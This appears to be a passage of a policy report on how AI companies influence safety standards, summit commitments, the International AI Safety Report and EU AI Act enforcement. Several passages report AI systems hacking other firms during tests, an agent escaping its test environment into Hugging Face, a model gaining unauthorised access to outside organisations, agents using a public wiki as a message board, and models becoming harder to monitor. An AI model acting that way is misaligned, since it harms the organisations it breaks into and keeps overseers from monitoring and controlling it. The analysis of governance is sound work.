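Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing services to AI developers, is a founding member of the consortium and also has its own agreement with the US center. The company announced that its research laboratory and the center would design new tests together, which Scale would then run for any developer that volunteered. A developer could test its model once and, if it wished, share the results with the safety institutes of several countries. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the announcement wasn't mainly about dangerous abilities.

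Scale argues for the arrangement on the grounds that, without outside testers, a government would have to build its own testing operation, which would be expensive, slow and probably too small for the demand. Small developers would also get access to tests that the center has no staff to run for them. If the center helps write the test, it keeps some control over the standard even when a company runs the test.

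The weak point is that developers decide whether the center sees the results. A developer with a poor score can fix the model or keep quiet, and officials may never learn that the test took place. Scale also has an interest in pleasing developers, because they are its customers. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A rival developer would now have to hand an unreleased model to a company partly owned by Meta, and the government would have to trust Scale's tests of Meta's models. Published test methods and repeat tests by the center would reduce the risk of biased testing, but they wouldn't do much to stop developers from withholding poor results.

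### A new agenda

The clearest change to the consortium's agenda came from the government. In March 2025, after President Trump had replaced Biden's AI policy, NIST sent members an amended agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Biometric Update linked the change to Trump's order against "ideological bias" in AI. According to B&T, which cited Wired, NIST also removed tools for tracking misinformation and deepfakes from the agreement and told one working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position". Companies may have lobbied for the wider change in policy, but nothing in these reports suggests that consortium members asked for the new wording.

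NIST made the turn official on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the consortium and invited new members. NIST said the group would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. It set up six task groups:

- One writes early drafts of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
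- One develops tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in an existing NIST programme.
- One looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- One works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models. Its goal is to make the models usable for intelligence analysis.
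- One produces templates for documenting data, models, systems and tests.
- One restarts the earlier work on chemical and biological security.

Safety is no longer in the name, but some of the work still concerns it. At least three of the groups deal with things that can go wrong, though the intelligence project does so from the point of view of a user who wants a dependable product.

### Zero drafts

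In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards, through committees in which companies are heavily represented. A committee that starts without a draft can take years. NIST first collects suggestions from companies and other interested groups and helps turn them into an early draft, called a "zero draft", that is as thorough as possible. It then submits the draft to a private standards organisation, whose committee can revise, adopt or drop it.

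The zero draft should save time, and it gives smaller organisations a chance to comment before the committee stage, since many of them can't afford to attend years of meetings. The first text also tends to shape the final one, because committee members spend their time amending the existing draft. The zero draft is therefore a good place for a public body to use its influence, provided that NIST's own experts can judge the suggestions they receive.

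Companies can argue over a standard twice, first over NIST's "zero draft" and then in the standards committee, where NIST no longer controls the text. The committee can remove a demanding test that NIST kept in its draft. Any resulting standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. To find out whether this process weakens standards, someone would have to compare each zero draft with the version the committee adopts.

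### After the restart

In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from late July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. The public signs of activity since then are mostly administrative. On 20 October NIST updated the membership list and the page for new applicants, where it now invites them to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence". The page lists 11 fields of expertise instead of the original 17. NIST has removed safety, fairness, red-teaming and the study of AI's social setting, and added "security vulnerabilities".

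Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* on 8 October that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force would work with six leading developers. The director of national intelligence may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that happens, the companies that build the strongest models could write the standards that matter most to them without going through the consortium and its 187 members.

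### Equal membership, unequal staff

Even inside the consortium, members can't all take part to the same extent. The $1,000 fee is small, but participation also takes substantial staff time. An organisation that gave each of the six task groups one day of an expert's time a week would need more than one full-time person. That is a negligible share of the staff at Google or Amazon, but over a tenth of the staff at a nonprofit with ten employees. Everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly, must also be named in the organisation's agreement with NIST, which adds some paperwork and means a small group can't just send whoever is free that day.

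Academics and civil society groups raised the imbalance with the US center in September 2024. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records their concern that safety institutes had held high-profile talks with large companies that had the resources to shape governance. The participants wanted smaller companies and open-source developers included, and suggested incentives for civil society groups to help report harms from AI. NIST couldn't pay such groups through the consortium agreement, so any payment would need a separate grant.

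Broad membership still has some value. A university researcher or a bank's risk manager can point out a flaw in a proposed test that a developer would rather not mention, and one good objection may be enough to get it fixed. But they must be in the right group and have time to read the draft. The number of members doesn't show how often that happens, and NIST hasn't published the attendance records or drafts with named contributors that could.

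Members can't easily fill the gap themselves. The amended agreement limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to a short approved statement, and NIST's press office must clear opinion articles. The approved text makes clear that NIST endorses no product, so one purpose of the limit is probably to stop companies from using membership as advertising. It would also make it hard for a nonprofit to tell the public that developers had dominated its task group.

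## Company participation in AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

AI companies have also helped write safety promises that governments then publicly endorsed. Since 2023, the hosts of international AI summits have asked developers to commit to safety measures, many of which at least one developer had already adopted. The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science. Companies may comment on drafts of the report but do not sign it.

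### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak left the Downing Street meeting of May 2023 with a promise of early access to models and a sense of urgency. He told The New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", meaning Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Officials couldn't easily check this claim at the time, though it turned out to be a fair warning. It also promoted the companies' products while inviting scrutiny of them.

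That July, seven American companies made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House. The British government then asked developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November, and several did. To help readers judge these policies, officials issued a guide, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which describes nine practices:

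- Six were things that many leading companies had promised in July, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting the weights from theft.
- "Responsible capability scaling" closely resembled a policy that Anthropic had published in September. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as its models improve, and when it will pause.
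- Officials added two more, monitoring for misuse and auditing training data.

Officials said they had worked with companies, academics and civil society groups on the guide. They didn't require any of the nine practices, and wrote that companies would be "best placed to determine their applicability".

The guide set a stricter standard for risk thresholds, the points at which a company would have to act. Each threshold should rest on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Officials also suggested setting thresholds deliberately low, in case a model overshot them. They accepted that testing was not yet advanced enough to catch every risk this way.

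Companies attended the summit, but its main text, the Bletchley Declaration, was an agreement between 28 countries and the EU. Companies agreed to a detailed safety text at the next summit.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Later, a few more joined, and Chinese developers signed a separate set of commitments in China.

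Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The 2023 White House promises did not include a commitment to stop under such conditions.

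The companies set the thresholds themselves. They should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they chose. Two companies could therefore both keep the commitments even if one stops when its model helps a novice make a known biological weapon and the other waits until its model helps an expert design a new one. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But they omit the British guide's requirement that separate observers would agree, as well as the audits of training data that British officials had added to the companies' list. Nobody has shown that companies asked for either omission.

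No public record shows who drafted which line. The best evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, who had just joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind, one of the companies about to sign. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that colleagues asked for his input on the wording in his "very first few days" to make sure the technical details were right. British officials evidently had some control over the text and wanted their own expert to check it. Irving doesn't say what he changed, if anything, but without someone like him, officials would have depended on the signatories' engineers to tell them whether a clause made technical sense.

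The commitments are voluntary, and the companies may change their approach as the science develops. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Seoul text did not give governments a say in such revisions. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds in time for the French summit, but the summit produced none.

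The frameworks did spread, however. In 2025, about two years after Anthropic adopted its voluntary policy, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework. The idea passed through a British guide and an international commitment before becoming state law, and developers set their own thresholds at every stage.

### Paris and New Delhi

The French government devoted much of its AI Action Summit, in February 2025, to investment and wider access to AI. About 60 countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Companies weren't parties to the statement, and their contribution on safety was the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon didn't publish theirs until that month, and xAI offered only a draft. No government or summit body was responsible for deciding whether a framework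 was good enough, so a company could meet the deadline with a thin one.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's government announced another set of commitments from large foreign developers and Indian start-ups. The companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, and to improve tests of their models across languages and cultures. Governments could learn a good deal from the usage data, which few outside the companies have. But the companies decide what to collect and how to summarise it, and the commitments set no common format or minimum amount. The commitments also barely addressed the severe risks that the Seoul text focused on. Those risks went back on the agenda that autumn, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

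### The White House accord

In the United States, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote much of the Trump AI accord himself. He discussed the idea with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president in September 2026. Stan (2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape it. The accord was signed within about a week of the dinner.

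Trump signed it with the leaders of Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The single page asks each company for four layers of control, which Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
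- An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports.

The concern about hacking was well founded, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their programs had hacked other firms, and even government agencies, during supposedly controlled tests, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The accord sets no penalties and no timetable, and none of its four layers gives the US center a role. A company "partners" with its auditor, which suggests that the company chooses it. The companies will also meet regularly to agree standards. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". A few months earlier, Sunak had told The New York Times that companies couldn't be left to mark their own homework.

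The accord's effect is hard to judge. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that companies had already adopted or promised some of its steps. An outside audit that reports to a board committee could still be an improvement for a company that has neither. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Almost six weeks later, ABC News reported that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

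The drafting may matter more in the long run. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress does so, it will start from a text that a regulated company proposed. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that the accord couldn't stop incidents, but that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing.

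### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies that evening. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, listed nine countries and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI had dropped off the list without explanation.

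The text also changed slightly. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Neither government has said who asked for the addition or how much of the text companies drafted.

Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised ways to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", which matters because outsiders see little of what companies run in-house. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets the UK institute test its models can therefore continue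 as before, and a company that allows no outside testing can do the same if it judges such testing inappropriate.

Other promises depend on work not yet done. Signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in a country that has none. They will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, but the declaration doesn't define the format or what counts as sensitive. On serious incidents, they agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration also leaves "frontier model" undefined and sets no shared limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

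The declaration names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, and mentions neither the 2025 Paris summit nor New Delhi. Signatures have become patchier since Seoul:

| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
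| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

Not every missing signature was a refusal. As a French company, Mistral had no obvious place in a White House pact. But Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign even though the heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended Trump's lunch. The US government didn't sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions.

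A text that needs company signatures can be only as strict as the most reluctant signatory will accept. Suppose five developers would accept audit rules with a strictness of at most 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. If the host wants all five to sign, the limit is 3. Leaving out the most reluctant company raises it to 5. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but it still had many qualifications, so either the remaining signatories or the governments wanted them.

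Governments wrote a stricter text when they acted without companies. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, said that the most advanced models should face compulsory tests and independent review. AFP noted that the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France didn't sign. The comparison is imperfect, because countries with few leading developers have less to lose from strict rules, and a call to other governments is easy to make. But Canada is home to the developer Cohere, and seven weeks after calling for mandatory tests, it and Cohere both signed a declaration that asks for them "where appropriate".

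### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a shared review of what scientists know about advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations.

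More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio leads a group of writers, drawn mostly from universities and research organisations, who read the literature and draft the chapters. Staff at the UK institute help run the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the United Nations, each nominate a member of a separate expert advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, took part in the first edition but didn't back the second.

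Companies have no seats on that panel as companies. Their staff can review drafts, as civil society groups do, and point out errors or missing evidence. The writers decide whether to accept a comment. Under Bengio's leadership, they had "full discretion" over the content, so neither a government nominee nor a company reviewer could veto a sentence. The writers thank reviewers in the published editions but don't reproduce their comments, so outsiders can't tell how often a company objected or whether the writers changed the text in response.

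Bengio has his own views about policy, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to work on safer AI, endorsed the Paris Call. Many developers find him too cautious, and the endorsement doesn't make him their spokesman. But although the Report is independent of companies, it isn't necessarily neutral on every question about AI.

Companies have far more influence over the Report as sources than as reviewers. The Report has to rely on what developers publish for many facts about the newest systems, because its writers can't run unreleased models or read internal test results. One of the most important findings in the 2026 edition is that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers made this decision and produced most of the test results behind it. This evidence is more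 believable because it was awkward for the companies. If a developer ran no such test, or didn't disclose one, the Report would have had no evidence from that developer to include.

The 2026 edition acknowledges this dependence, warning that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary and that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. It can compare company figures on hacking and safeguards against misuse with academic studies and the UK institute's own tests, but it has little outside evidence to compare with the companies' accounts of training methods and in-house use.

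### Signing a text and supplying its evidence

Companies have much less power over the wording of the International AI Safety Report than over that of a summit declaration. A company that dislikes a sentence in a declaration can refuse to sign, and the host may soften the wording to get its signature, but to change the report it has to persuade the writers that the sentence is wrong. The report can therefore describe a risk that no developer would endorse and note that experts disagree about it, whereas a declaration tends to leave out what its signatories can't agree on.

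A summit can produce new promises. Sixteen companies committed at one to publish safety frameworks, which gave outsiders something specific to hold them to. The Report reviews the literature and describes what companies have done, so it can't commit them to anything. Its authority also depends on readers believing that its writers are independent, so a developer gains more by choosing carefully what to publish than by pressing the writers over the wording.

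The summits and the report also influence each other. The 2026 International AI Safety Report counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework during 2025, and treats these frameworks as a main part of how the industry manages severe risk. Companies wrote most of them under the Seoul commitments, which had grown out of earlier company policies. The report confirms that the frameworks exist and compares their contents, but it found much less evidence on whether the measures work in practice. Companies hold most of the records that might settle this.

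## Provider self-assessment and industry input in the European Union

The European Union has turned some of what companies promised at the summits into law. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risk of severe harm, reduce it and report serious incidents. But the AI Act leaves most of the judgments to the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The provider determines whether its model falls under the strictest rules, decides how much risk is acceptable and concludes that the model is fit to release. The AI Office receives the provider's account and, since August 2026, has been able to compel it to supply more information.

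### How a developer assesses its own model

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which have the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

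Engineers usually estimate that figure for a standard language model by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights comes to 9 × 10²⁴ if trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if trained on 20 trillion, which is over it. Users could hardly tell the two models apart, and developers seldom publish both numbers, so the Office depends on the developer to calculate the figure honestly. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also put a model in this group on its own initiative.

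The Act says little about how to assess a risk. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, an assessment goes as follows:

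1. The developer writes a safety framework of the kind that companies promised in Seoul, with its own risk levels and safeguards, and gives the Office a copy.
2. The developer tests the model for four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It must also look for other systemic risks.
3. It compares the results with its own criteria and decides whether to go ahead.
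4. It sends the Office a model report with its tests, safeguards and reasons for release. The report is due by the day the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version.

The Office doesn't approve the model at any of these steps, and the full report may arrive after the model goes on sale. The developer must reassess the model if its capabilities later change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the developer also decides which changes count as material.

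Some of the judgments in these documents look like technical details. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI cautiously assumed that it could have done the task and scored the refusal as a success. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone won't settle such choices, because they depend partly on what people mean by "safe". The Code asks developers to justify some choices, including their criteria for accepting a risk, but lets them decide how much justification is enough. Officials also have to notice such a choice before they can ask about it.

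### What the Office can demand

The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), it can fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

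The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, left these powers in place but postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were still being negotiated, concluded that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

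The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access officials can demand for their own tests. They can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. They can make the company stop logging their work and can set a minimum connection speed. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test.

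The EU can order companies to provide access to a model's weights and not to log the EU's tests, whereas British officials had to do without the weights and negotiate a promise about logging. In an emergency, the EU can also keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, before it opens the proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The Office still needs people who can use model weights once it gets them. The procedure also gives the developer a large part in the remedy. Before the Commission orders a measure, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This is probably the quickest way to get a fix that works, but officials have to judge whether the company's proposal is enough.

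### The first requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient.

Mätzler reports that the first formal requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information" and included additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to say how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. A company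 that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then risks a fine.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't sent the safety request to every developer because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. A good informal relationship could therefore spare a company a formal request, which saves both sides time if the company is candid. But the specific penalty for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so officials had less protection against misleading answers from the companies they talked to most.

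Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Its questions, listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), were how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

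The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it applies to models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the companies' testing. It doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a closed environment doesn't clearly count as such testing. If the lawyers are right, the Office will have the least authority over models before they go on the market, which is also when it knows least about them.

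Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a Commission spokesman wouldn't say when the Commission received it. KIberblick notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the agents' activity for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a recall or a fine. Three think tanks and campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories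 want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including figures for computing power.

### Who wrote the Code

Under the Act, the Commission could invite developers to help draw up the Code that would apply to them. Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical safeguards. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, missed the 2 May deadline, and finished on 10 July.

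Most participants attended large online meetings and sent written comments. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl alleged that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They said civil society groups had little chance to speak at the large meetings, where participants typed questions and voted on one another's.

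The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It justified them by saying that developers were the Code's main addressees, and said that all participants would receive minutes. The chairs presented each draft as a response to everyone's comments. In their introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they credited participants' feedback with "substantial changes" and asked for more feedback.

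Corporate Europe Observatory is right about the access, which the Commission never denied. There was a good reason for it, because the chairs needed to know whether a company could carry out a test that the Code required, and a thousand people can't usefully discuss that in one meeting. But other participants see the minutes only afterwards. If an engineer tells the chairs that a test is impossible, an outside researcher who knows better can't object during the meeting.

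### Two provisions, draft by draft

The published drafts give some evidence of whether the access changed the text. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The second limited this to illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of further risks that developers could consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights was becoming voluntary. The final Code is somewhat stricter than the third draft, because developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for additional systemic risks, but discrimination is still not on the short list of risks that every signatory has to test for.

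That change reduced the companies' work and may have been a response to large developers' complaints that the drafts went beyond the Act. It could also have come from a narrower reading of the law, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The drafts alone don't show which argument persuaded the chairs.

Industry got less of what it wanted on outside testing. The third draft still required independent assessment of most systemic-risk models before release. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called these assessments burdensome and noted that they remained from the earlier drafts. The final Code kept the requirement, with exceptions, and the companies still signed. The chairs evidently didn't accept everything that companies told them.

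### Outside evaluators and "appropriate" access

Under the final Code, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a systemic-risk model. It can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early enough and couldn't find any with the right qualifications. The developer first decides for itself whether either exception applies, but must explain its decision to the Office. Because so few organisations can do this work, the second exception could apply often.

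Under the Code, evaluators must have "appropriate" access to the model, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues found that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. It lists three possible standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes", without tying any to a particular level of access.

The vagueness is understandable, because the chairs wanted a "future-proof" text that would suit the next generation of models, and a precise list of tools might have been out of date within a year. But "best practice" depends on what developers already do. If every company gives its evaluators four days and a chat window, that starts to look like best practice. The Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days is a useful exception to the vagueness because anyone can check it.

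The Office has begun to work out the remaining details. It held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator, and published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In January 2027 it will hold another workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks whether such evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, what they should be free to publish, and when a developer could delay or redact their findings.

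The Office will also consult developers on these questions. It particularly wants proposals from people who have carried out embedded evaluations, are about to, or have published plans for them. Few people have carried one out, and those who have could do so only because a developer gave them access.

### The Office's own experts

The unit that handles advanced models is small, so the Office also relies on outside experts. The largest group is the Scientific Panel, whose 60 specialists the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to classify and test models, and can warn the Office of a systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a formal alert needs a simple majority of the panel and can lead the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model or place it under the stricter rules.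 The panel can also initiate a request for information if a third of its members support it.

The alert is a useful check on self-assessment because it doesn't depend on a developer's notification. But panel members need some reason to suspect a model, and they have mostly public information unless they get more through the Office. The panel first met in person on 23 November, after a special meeting in October on loss of control and on models that are becoming harder to monitor.

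Panel members have to be independent of developers. They serve in a personal capacity and sign declarations of interest, which the European Commission publishes with their biographies. Most work at universities, and no country has more than three members. The rules don't exclude people who have worked in the industry. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which needs developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models. Without members like these, the panel would know much less about how frontier companies work internally.

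The panel's independence from the Office is less clear. Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code now sit on the panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know what the text was meant to achieve, but may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom the Office hired as its lead scientific adviser, is also on the panel's published list of members.

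The Commission can also pay outsiders to test models. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts for technical help, worth about €9 million in total. Most covered a particular kind of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and one was for software to test AI agents. The €9 million is a one-off sum, equal to roughly an eighth of the UK institute's annual spending.

When the Commission appoints an expert to carry out a compulsory evaluation, the July regulation requires it to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would rule out some of the few organisations that have tested a leading model before. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves beyond doubt that the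 expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This high standard of proof should stop companies from rejecting every evaluator they are wary of.

A separate Advisory Forum openly includes industry representatives. Its 174 members come from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. In November they elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy & Technology's European branch and the other from a Portuguese AI analytics company.

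### The standards committee

Companies have a more direct role in writing Europe's technical standards for AI. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards for high-risk AI systems at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. For most high-risk systems, the company then checks its own compliance, so the wording of the standard largely determines what the law requires in practice.

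Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies hold a similar share of places, 52%, in the American consortium. The count doesn't measure votes, which belong to the national standards bodies, and consultants may work for many kinds of clients. But drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, and a company with several experts on the committee can follow every working group, while a small charity has to choose one.

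The committee has also affected the timing of the law. It fell behind schedule, and the Commission linked the new date it proposed for the high-risk rules to whether the standards were ready. Companies gained at least 16 more months before the rules applied to them. Nobody has shown that companies deliberately slowed the work, and volunteers drafting standards for a new technology could easily miss a deadline anyway.

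JTC 21's current work doesn't cover general-purpose models, for which the Code serves a similar purpose. Under the Act, developers can rely on the Code only until a European standard for their models exists. The standards organisations would write that standard too, without independent chairs in charge of the drafting.

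## Industry-led safety standards and commitments in China

China's leading AI developers have made safety promises similar to those Western companies made in Seoul, and they help write the standards that Chinese officials use to judge chatbots. They do both through bodies that look like industry groups or technical committees but are backed by a ministry or state agency. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, participates in most of these bodies.

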